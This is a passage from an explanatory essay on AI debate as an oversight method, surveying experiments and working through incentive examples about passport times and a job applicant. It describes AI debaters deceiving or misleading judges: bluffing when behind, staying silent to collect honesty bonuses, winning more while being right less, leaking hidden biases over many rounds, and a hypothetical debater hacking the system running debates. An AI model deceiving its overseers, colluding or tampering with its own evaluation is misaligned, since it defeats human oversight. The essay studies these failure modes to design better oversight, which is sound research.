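They also tested whether training could overcome bad intentions by instructing Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, and once wrote that she was "supposed to give a wrong answer". By the end of training she ignored the instruction and solved the problems about as well as usual. This is encouraging, but Kenton and colleagues call it a mild test, and an instruction in a prompt is much easier to train away than a goal that a system has learned and is trying to hide.

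### More wins and fewer right answers

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, measured how winning diverges from being right. Its researchers took many answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the same question and selected those the judge rated highest. This imitates some of the effect of training a model but costs less. On programming problems, the more answers they selected from, the more often the selected answer won and the less often it was correct. Adding a critic reversed this, so the answers won less often but were correct more often.

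A debater's win rate is poor evidence that debate is working. The programming problems failed Hubinger's condition for outer alignment when the judge worked alone, even though the answer key showed exactly what people wanted.

Arcadia Alignment also found that selecting the most damaging criticisms made no clear difference to accuracy compared with using an ordinary criticism. If this holds more generally, the benefit comes from having a critic and not from the contest between two debaters who keep improving. In Kenton and colleagues' early trials, however, a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice did no better than no critic at all. The results may differ because choosing the best of 10 or 20 answers gives Alice far fewer chances to find the judge's weaknesses than a long training run does. A fixed critic may therefore be enough at first but fail later.

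### People as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the newest large study with human judges, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They collected 507 judgements on little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers told each copy which statement to defend and gave it three turns of up to 100 words.

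Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. In a comparison group, participants talked to a consultant, a single AI system that argued for one assigned answer, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps human judges but consultancy doesn't.

However, the two groups differed in accuracy before the discussion. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin afterwards, accuracy in both groups would have been about 50%. The debate group would still have gained nearly nine points, more than half of its actual gain, and the consultancy group would have lost about one. Getting people to doubt a misconception has some value, but the only evidence that debate led them to the truth is the 7.6 points by which their final accuracy exceeded 50%.

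In another version, participants read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same subject. This comes closer to testing a considered verdict, since people who have really reconsidered a subject such as supersonic aircraft should also do better on related questions. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carries over, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 1.0).

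Debate helped AI judges less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Letting judges discuss the debate among themselves didn't reliably help either. In panels of similar judges, a lone judge who was right switched to the majority's answer more often than a lone judge who was wrong. In diverse panels, the opposite happened. Discussion can therefore move a panel away from the truth, so a more considered verdict isn't necessarily a more accurate one.

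An earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also found that debate improved human accuracy, by 6.9%, while consultancy did not.

### Knowing more and thinking better

In 2018, AI systems were weaker than people at most tasks, so Irving and colleagues couldn't easily test debaters more capable than the judge. They proposed instead to give the debaters information that the judge can't see, which in their words replaces "thinks better" with "knows more". Much of the early research followed this plan, usually with QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages.

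In the first experiments, Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people debate the questions in one or two turns, and judges became no more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) then let the debaters, but not the judge, read the passage, and found that judges did better with debate than with a consultant who was wrong half the time. According to Zhang and colleagues, the consultant caused many of the judges' mistakes by obscuring the relevant evidence. Debates between skilled people helped the judges, but debates between copies of GPT-4 didn't have the same effect.

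When Khan and colleagues (2024) made AI debaters more persuasive, judges became more accurate. When they made consultants stronger, judges agreed with the consultants more and, as Recchia and colleagues note, became less accurate. This contrast is some of the best evidence for debate, because it suggests that persuasive skill on both sides helps judges find the truth.

The comparison with consultancy can flatter debate, though. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a researcher recalled that the AI judge in earlier work believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If a judge does so whether or not the consultant is right, and the consultant is right half the time, the judge's accuracy is

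0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%.

Such a judge would do just as well by guessing, so nearly any method would look good by comparison. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, dealt with this by training a calibrated judge. They also trained the debaters to win, again with the passage hidden from the judge. Judges still became more accurate as the debaters improved, but not as consultants did.

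*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, programming, logic and questions with images, using judges weaker than the debaters. When the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate had a smaller advantage and didn't consistently beat asking the judge to answer without a debate.

Debate is easier when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. Suppose only the debaters have the passport office's latest notice. Alice says a passport takes two weeks, Bob quotes the line giving the time as eight weeks, and the judge needs no special skill to see who is right. Now suppose the judge also has the notice, but it contains 40 pages of rules about which applications count as urgent. The judge has all the facts but needs help with the reasoning. Bob may have found Alice's mistake, but a judge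 who couldn't follow the rules alone may not be able to follow his explanation either.

The judge's accuracy before the debate also differs. Without the passage, a judge can do little better than guess, so almost any quotation helps. A judge who can see the whole problem may already be right most of the time, so a clever argument can raise their accuracy less and lower it more.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suspect that when earlier experiments hid a passage from the judge, some of the gains from debate came from finding evidence rather than from checking answers better. They therefore showed the judge everything and used programming problems and visual puzzles. They also let each debater and consultant argue for its own answer, whereas consultants in most earlier studies sometimes had to defend an answer they would not have chosen.

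One study tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge. In three pairs, the judge scored 14 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy, and in the other two debate made no difference. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by always giving the same verdict. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. This explanation is a reasonable hypothesis, but five pairs are too few to confirm it. The study's forum summary, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, reports similar gains in mathematics.

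Debate's success with hidden passages is still relevant to real systems, since Lechner and colleagues expect much of AI systems' advantage to come from facts that people haven't learned. But the experiments give debaters both extra knowledge and an easy way to prove it. Future systems will probably have only the extra knowledge, because a system that learned a fact from millions of pages usually can't produce a document that the judge already trusts.

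### The limits of an answer key

An answer key is very good at exposing failure. It showed that Alice's answers got worse as her reward rose, which nobody could have learned from the judge's verdicts. But a key works only for questions that people have already settled. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether their results will carry over to tasks without a key, where they expect a judge to find it harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones.

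Training the judge doesn't avoid the problem. Anthropic (2023) planned to train judges on questions whose answers the experimenters knew. A judge trained this way may learn which kinds of argument tend to be right about short stories, then rely on the same patterns when judging AI research, where they may not hold.

Answer keys can also be wrong. Elasky and colleagues looked for suitable problem sets and found that most were either too easy for current models or unreliably labelled. If 5% of a key's answers are wrong, a debater who is always right will score 95%, while one who has learned the key's mistakes can score 100%.

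Scoring against an answer key also doesn't distinguish honest mistakes from lies. Recchia and colleagues mention a proposal that would help, which is to score how far a method rewards truth-telling over deception.

None of these experiments measures usefulness, agreement with a considered verdict, or harm. Programming problems come closest to measuring usefulness, because people generally want programs that work, but a program that passes every test gets full marks even if nobody can read it. Experiments with hidden passages could test agreement with a considered verdict with little extra work, by having the judge read the whole passage after the debate, take as long as necessary, and answer again. The debate would count as successful if the two verdicts matched, regardless of the answer key. The passage is only a crude substitute for the full argument tree, but it contains nearly everything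 relevant to the question.

The best evidence on safety comes from Elasky and colleagues, who measure how often judges accept wrong answers separately from how often they reject right ones. Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected right answers about as often as before. Accepting a wrong answer is usually the more dangerous mistake, because it also teaches the model that bad work earns a reward. But this measure counts all wrong answers equally, however much harm they would do.

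Rare disasters are a further difficulty. Suppose a debater answers 1,000 test questions without a single mistake. Its true error rate could still be 0.3%, because a system with that rate would pass the same test about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.003)^1,000 ≈ 5%.

An error rate of 0.3% would mean 30 bad outputs in 10,000. To bring the upper limit on the error rate down to one in a million, experimenters would need about three million questions, all answered correctly. Even then, a system that behaves well only in tests could pass.

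Scores miss some discoveries altogether. Barnes and colleagues found obfuscated arguments by studying how people argued about physics, not by counting who won.

### An experiment that would separate the four standards

On most questions with an answer key, the true answer is also useful, safe and what a careful judge would conclude. To find out which of these properties a set of debate rules rewards, experimenters need questions on which no answer has all four.

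A debate experiment could use old passport applications, each with a known outcome and a file describing the case. Suppose one application took three weeks. Its file also shows that, of 100 similar applications, 20 took three weeks, 70 took five and 10 took eight. The debaters know the actual outcome, but they can quote only from the file, and the judge sees only what they quote. The debaters can choose from four answers to the question "How long will this passport take?"

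| Answer | True of this application? | Verdict of people who read the whole file? | Travellers in 100 similar cases who would miss their flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than a day | Yes | No | 100 |
| Three weeks | Yes | No | 80 |
| Five weeks | No | Yes | 10 |
| Eight weeks | No | No | 0 |

The last column assumes that travellers apply exactly as far ahead as the answer suggests, or two days ahead if they hear only "more than a day". The verdict in the middle column is a guess. The experimenters would check it by giving the whole file to a separate group and asking for that group's best estimate.

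If the winner should be true, "more than a day" and "three weeks" are equally good. If it should be the most useful true answer, "three weeks" should win, because this traveller can use it to work out exactly when to apply. If it should reflect considered judgement, "five weeks" should win, because the file contains no evidence that this case was unusual. If it should be safe to act on, "eight weeks" should win, because it is the only answer that gives every traveller enough time to get a passport before flying.

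The experimenters would train debaters on several hundred such files and record which answer they learned to open with. They would need to include files on which all four standards agree, because debaters who failed on those would simply be bad at debating. They could then change the judge's instructions or the rules and see whether the opening answer changed as intended.

"Five weeks" would probably win under most instructions. Alice can say that this passport took three weeks, but she can't prove it, and Bob can point to the 70 cases that took five. If "five weeks" won even when the judge was told to reward the truth, the experimenters would know that the rules were in practice producing considered verdicts. With an ordinary test and an answer key, they would record this result as a mistake by the judge.

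## How the chosen property changes the rules

Changing the judge's instruction is the simplest way to aim a debate at a different target property, but other rules also affect which answer wins. These rules set which answers the debaters may give, how a verdict becomes a reward, and what happens when neither side makes a good case. The question "Should we interview Eve?", from Irving and colleagues, shows how much these rules depend on the target. The debaters get Eve's résumé and links to her past work. Suppose the job is for a data analyst, the advertisement lists three requirements, and the employer has time for one more interview.

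### Four games about Eve

In the table, the instruction to reward "the most useful true thing" comes from Irving and colleagues, and the question and repeated debates in the last column follow Buhl and colleagues. The other entries illustrate what each view seems to require. All four games are zero-sum.

| | True | Most useful true answer | Considered verdict | Safe to act on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
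| Question debated | Does Eve meet all three requirements? | Should we interview Eve? | Would this employer interview Eve after hearing every argument? | Is inviting Eve the right next action? |
| Judge's instruction | Choose the answer that matches the facts, even if it doesn't help | Choose the debater who said the most useful true thing for this employer | Settle the last disputed point by the employer's own standards | Rule out answers that could do serious harm, then choose the most useful |
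| Answers allowed | Yes, no or can't tell | Any short answer | Yes, no or can't tell | Invite, reject or refer to a person |
| Payoff | Share of the judges' votes | Difference between the answers' ratings | Share of the judges' votes | Difference in ratings, but a proven serious harm loses outright |
| If the debate is inconclusive | Report that the file doesn't settle it | Report what information would settle it | Report that the employer's standards don't settle it | Refer to a person |
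| Check before acting | Confirm the disputed facts | Confirm that the answer fits the employer's needs | Compare with people who have read the whole file | Repeat the debate and inspect the transcript |

The first game has to replace the question "Should we interview Eve?", because it has no true answer until somebody says what would make an interview worthwhile. Whether Eve has a degree does have a true answer, which the employer can find out by phoning a university. But if 80 other applicants also meet all three requirements, knowing that Eve meets them doesn't help the employer choose among them.

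The second game keeps the original question and lets the debaters answer in their own words. Alice can say, "Interview her, but ask about the payroll project, because some of the code looks copied." A fixed list of answers would exclude that response. If the file doesn't settle the question, the most useful answer may be to ask Eve for an hour of sample work.

In the third game, the judges apply the employer's standards instead of their own tastes. They accept whatever the debaters agree on and settle only the point still in dispute. The employer may want to be fair to people who have cared for relatives, but also to hire someone with unbroken experience. If these standards conflict in Eve's case, the judges can't reach a verdict by learning more facts, and the employer has to decide which standard matters more.

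The fourth game treats the two mistakes differently. A wrong invitation wastes an hour of the employer's time, but a wrong rejection may lose Eve the job, and nobody finds out because the employer never meets her. If the same system screens 10,000 applicants, a slight bias against people with career gaps could affect hundreds of them. So the system might send invitations automatically but require three debates in a row to support a rejection, just as Buhl and colleagues would use a research paper only if it passed every one of several debates.

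If a single debate wrongly supports rejecting a suitable candidate 10% of the time, and the errors are independent, all three debates will do so 0.1% of the time. If a single debate supports a justified rejection 95% of the time, all three will do so 86% of the time, and a person will have to review the other 14%. That extra work is reasonable for the employer to take on, but repeating the debate doesn't correct a prejudice that affects all three.

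### When Eve's case is thin

Suppose the employer requires more than half of a candidate's past projects to be relevant to the job, and Eve has 30 projects. Alice says that 20 are relevant. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 15 are relevant, so at least five of the 20 she counted are not. If Bob picks one of the 20 at random, he will expose a false claim at least a quarter of the time. Over ten such debates, the chance that he exposes at least one is about 94%.

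If Alice says that 16 are relevant, a single mistake is enough to overturn her conclusion, and picking one at random would find it only one time in 16. In that case she loses under Li and colleagues' rule against fragile arguments, while Buhl and colleagues' protocol returns no answer.

Under Li and colleagues' rule, honest play is a dominant strategy for both debaters on each question separately, meaning that it is best whatever the other does. This is an advantage in training over prover-estimator debate, where the guarantee against false answers holds only on average over many questions and Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's.

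For Eve, though, the difference between a loss and no answer could decide whether she gets an interview. If all 16 projects are relevant, she meets the employer's standard, but she will miss out because her case is close if the employer treats Alice's loss as a "no". The loss shows only that Alice's argument isn't robust to errors. The true and considered-verdict games should report that as "can't tell", and the safe game should pass the application to a person. Li and colleagues' rule can still determine the debaters' rewards, because the training score and the message to the user can differ.

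### Who chooses the sides

Irving and colleagues let both debaters choose the same answer, partly to avoid training anyone to deceive, but they assign sides in their experiments. In a game they built for human players, two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see, and each may reveal one pixel. If both players could choose their answers, they might both tell the truth out of habit, and the experiment would show nothing about lies.

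When the rules force one player to lie, the lie soon becomes hard to defend. Alice says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye, and Bob says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that if it were grass, there would also be green at the top or bottom of a thin rectangle around the spot. Irving and colleagues report that the honest player usually won, though they played only informally.

Khan and colleagues also assigned sides in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). People who couldn't see a story answered 88% of questions about it correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Assigning sides is a good way to test whether the truth has an advantage, but it doesn't show which answer a debater would choose to defend, and a trained system will make that choice itself.

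In their 2024 study of weak judges and strong debaters, Kenton and colleagues tested a compromise called open debate. One debater defends the answer it would give if simply asked, and the other must defend the opposite. They compared this with open consultancy, in which a single system argues for its own answer. The judge caught wrong answers much more often in open debate, but was somewhat less likely to accept right ones.

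Whether this is a good trade depends on the target. Suppose the first debater is right 84% of the time, as it was on Kenton and colleagues' questions that had neither a hidden article nor an image. The other rates in this table are invented to show the effect.

| | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts right answers | 95% | 90% |
| Judge accepts wrong answers | 80% | 50% |
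| Judge's overall accuracy | 83% | 84% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 14% | 10% |

The judge is about equally accurate in both, so an experimenter who measured only accuracy would have little reason to prefer either. But training on open debate would reward wrong answers less often, so someone who wanted safe answers would choose it even if overall accuracy fell slightly.

However, open debate also trains Bob to argue for falsehoods. If Alice is right 84% of the time and Bob must always oppose her, he defends a wrong answer in 84% of debates, and that share grows as Alice improves. It would be safer to let him attack her reasoning without claiming that the opposite is true, and to let him concede when he finds nothing wrong.

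Kenton and colleagues left fully free choice to future work. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) analyses a simple model of it. Two debaters know which of two answers is true, and each chooses one in turn. If they agree, there is no debate, and each has an even chance of getting the credit. If they disagree, the judge picks the answer with the stronger evidence.

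When the true answer is easier to support, Alice chooses it, because if she chose the false one, Bob would choose the true one and win alone. Bob then agrees with her because he would lose by disagreeing. When the false answer is easier to support, the same reasoning leads both to choose it, even if they would slightly prefer the user to be right, and the judge hears no objection. The model is very simple, but it shows why agreement between two debaters isn't evidence of truth by itself.

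The true and considered-verdict games can either assign Bob the opposite answer or let him choose his own, because "no" is the obvious opposite of "yes". In the useful game, Bob must be free to choose, because an answer like "interview her, but ask about the payroll project" has no single opposite. In the safe game, it is valuable to have an opponent who must look for flaws, but also to have a system that hasn't practised lying. Making Bob a critic who may concede seems the best compromise.

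### Rewards for gambling

Irving and colleagues compare a losing debater to a Go player who is behind and starts a large fight, which worsens the expected final score but gives the player some chance of winning. A losing debater can gamble by searching desperately for a subtle argument, which might turn up something important, but can also gamble by lying.

Suppose the judge scores Alice's case for Eve from 0 to 1, and she needs 0.5 to win. Her honest case is certain to get 0.4. She could instead claim that Eve led a project on which she was really an assistant. There is a 30% chance that the claim goes unchallenged and Alice gets 0.9. Otherwise she gets 0. The average score from bluffing is

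0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.27.

If only winning matters, Alice should bluff, because bluffing gives her a 30% chance and the honest case gives her none. If her reward is the score itself, she should make the honest case, because 0.4 is more than 0.27. Irving and colleagues suggest graded scores of this kind, where Alice receives a score between −1 and 1 and Bob receives its negative, so the game remains zero-sum. They admit that it is unclear how to ask people for such scores.

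They also point out that noisy win-or-lose verdicts can replace graded scores. Suppose each judge votes for Alice with a probability equal to the score her case deserves. A single judge's vote then gives her the same average reward as the score. But adding more judges to make the verdict more reliable can bring back the incentive to gamble.

| Alice's reward | Honest case | Bluff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if the score reaches 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
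| The score itself | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 1 if a single judge votes for her | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 1 if most of nine judges vote for her | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Her share of nine judges' votes | 0.40 | 0.27 |

With nine judges voting independently, a case that has a 0.4 chance of persuading each judge wins a majority only 27% of the time, while one with a 0.9 chance almost always does, so bluffing is again the better strategy. Rewarding Alice in proportion to her share of the votes keeps the benefit of hearing from nine people without making a narrow defeat as bad as a complete one.

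Win-or-lose scoring also makes the leading debater too cautious. Suppose Alice is certain to score 0.6, which is enough to win. She also knows a relevant fact that has an 80% chance of raising her score to 0.9 and a 20% chance of lowering it to 0.4. Mentioning it would raise her expected score to 0.8 but reduce her chance of winning from 100% to 80%, so she leaves it out.

Graded scores remove only the extra reward for taking risks. If the lie about the project had a 50% chance of success, it would score 0.45 on average and still beat the honest case's 0.4. Alice lies whenever the chance exceeds 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 44%. Bob's ability to expose lies therefore matters under either scoring rule.

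Some contests must have a single winner. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) studied contests in which forecasters care only about winning a prize. Suppose the closest forecast wins, and Alice thinks Eve has an 80% chance of passing a skills test but knows that Bob will say 90%. As in Barnes and Christiano's example, Alice does better by exaggerating. She estimates that she has a 20% chance of winning if she says 80%, and an 80% chance if she says 95%. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty strictly best.

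Their solution is a lottery in which more accurate forecasts have better odds. In the contest between Alice and Bob, each forecast could get a score of 1 minus the square of its error, and Alice's chance of winning would be

(1 + Alice's score − Bob's score) / 2.

By her own estimate, she has a 50.5% chance of winning if she honestly says 80% and a 49.4% chance if she says 95%. Honesty is now better by only about one percentage point, so training would need many contests to detect the difference.

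The lottery also needs an outcome to score against. In the true game, somebody can eventually check whether Eve meets the requirements. If the question is whether she would do well at an interview, the employer finds out only after inviting her, so if the employer follows a recommendation to reject her, the recommendation is never tested.

Safety creates a different problem for graded scores. If the worst possible outcome is 1,000 times as bad as a wasted interview and both have to fit on a scale from −1 to 1, a wasted interview lowers the score by only a thousandth of a point. Ordinary noise in the judges' ratings would hide so small a difference, so the safe game has a separate rule for serious harm.

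That rule needs a safeguard too. Suppose Bob gains 1 point for exposing an ordinary flaw and 10 for exposing a serious danger. If he has a 15% chance of persuading the judges of an imaginary danger, raising the alarm earns him 1.5 points on average, more than pointing out a real but ordinary flaw. If a failed alarm costs him 1 point, the average falls to

0.15 × 10 − 0.85 × 1 = 0.65,

and he does better to mention the real flaw. Too large a penalty would discourage him from reporting real dangers that are hard to prove.

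### Paying both debaters to look honest

An honest debater can lose to another honest debater, which may seem harsh. An employer might therefore want to pay both a bonus when the judge thinks neither has lied. But this invites the collusion that Irving and colleagues feared, because the judge can only reward debaters for appearing honest.

Suppose the winner gets 1 point, the loser gets 0, and two debaters who agree get half a point each. Alice says that everything in Eve's portfolio is Eve's own work. Bob knows that one project is copied, but the evidence is technical. Objecting earns him more on average than agreeing if he has more than a 50% chance of convincing the judge. If each debater also gets a bonus of 0.2 points when the judge thinks both are honest, agreeing with Alice earns Bob 0.7, so he objects only if his chance is above 70%. With a bonus of 0.5, he gains nothing by objecting,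 even if he is certain to convince the judge.

Bob stays silent because silence earns him a higher reward, so no secret agreement is necessary. The first objections he drops are the hardest to explain, which are the ones the judge most needs his help with.

Penalising both debaters for confusing the judge has a similar effect. Suppose a debater scores 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 if the judge is left confused, and Bob would draw, scoring 0, if he said nothing. If he raises a subtle flaw, he has a 60% chance of winning, a 20% chance of losing and a 20% chance of confusing the judge, so he scores 0.4 points on average. If each debater instead loses 3 points when the judge is confused, his average falls to −0.2, and he does better to say nothing.

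Under all four views, Bob needs to object when he sees a relevant problem, so a zero-sum payoff suits them all. It even suits protocols in which the debaters have different jobs, such as prover-estimator debate. Irving and colleagues add that debaters in a zero-sum game gain nothing from remembering earlier debates. If both could gain from silence, Bob could ignore Alice's lie today, expecting her to ignore his tomorrow.

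However, a zero-sum payoff rule doesn't guarantee that the actual contest is zero-sum. Irving and colleagues imagine a debater that breaks into the system running the debates and changes it so that both sides win forever. Its opponent would have a reason to report this only before the change took effect. The payoff rule therefore needs ordinary computer security as well.

### "Is this true?" or "Is this the right next action?"

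The wording of a debate's question can reverse the result. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a debate about a research agent's answer might be over whether the answer is true, while a debate about one of its actions might be over whether that action is the right next one for answering the research question.

Suppose Eve has a 20% chance of being suitable for the job. An interview costs £100, and finding a suitable analyst is worth £5,000. The best answer to "Is Eve suitable?" is "probably not", but an interview has an expected benefit of £1,000, so inviting her may still be the right next action. A true claim can also be irrelevant to the decision. Eve may never have managed a team, but that is no reason to reject her if the job doesn't involve managing one.

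The action question is harder to judge because the answer depends on the alternatives. If the employer has time for only one interview, Bob can show that inviting Eve is wrong by naming a better candidate, Frank, without showing that any claim about Eve is false. "Right" also has to be defined relative to a purpose. Buhl and colleagues specify one by asking whether an action helps to answer a particular research question. If an employer asks only whether rejecting Eve is "right", the debate could be about fairness, profit or anything else that might matter.

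Asking only about truth is also risky, because a blank research paper contains no false claims and would pass. For the final check on a paper, Buhl and colleagues therefore suggest asking whether it contains untrue claims and whether it is informative relative to the original question. The second question brings usefulness into a safety check, which is sensible because people can't act on a paper that tells them nothing.

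Neither wording controls what else the judge learns. In the game about the three requirements, Alice could support a correct "yes" with many facts. She might repeatedly choose ones that hint at Eve's age, such as her graduation year or an obsolete programming language she once used. Every statement would be true and the verdict would be right, but the employer would learn something that should not affect the decision.

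Holland and colleagues model this by giving a debater a second, hidden aim that it pursues while keeping its chance of winning acceptable. They show that each round may reveal very little, but the total revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In their model, a bias half as strong reveals about a quarter as much per round, so a patient debater could make up the difference in four times as many rounds. To counter this, they have the opponent look for a persistent bias across several rounds, which requires more work from the judge.

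A simpler option is to give the employer only the answer and let somebody with no say in the hiring inspect the transcript. This suits the true and safe games, but it suits the useful game less well because the employer may need the reasons to ask Eve good questions.

### Combining the four games

Several rules can stay the same whichever view the employer takes. The payoff should be zero-sum, a debater should lose if the opponent exposes a misleading statement, and a debater who admits ignorance should win only if they can justify it. Rewarding debaters by vote share is a good default, although the useful game needs ratings and the safe game needs its separate rule for serious harm.

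The wording of the question, the allowed answers and the handling of fragile cases all depend on the chosen property, and no set of rules is neutral. An employer who lets debaters write any short answer can't also guarantee a yes-or-no answer that somebody can check. Reporting "can't tell" protects against error when the goal is truth, but it may leave the employer with an empty interview slot when the goal is usefulness.

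The employer could run the three debates in sequence. The first would establish whether Eve meets the three requirements, and somebody would confirm any disputed facts. In the second, the debaters could rely on those facts while arguing about which advice is most useful. In the third, they would argue about whether the recommended action is safe. Some decisions would justify holding all three debates, but the employer would still need to say which result takes priority. Suppose the second debate ends with a recommendation to reject Eve because her code looks copied, and the third ends with a recommendation that a person ask her about it first. An employer who follows the third accepts a delay for the sake of safety.
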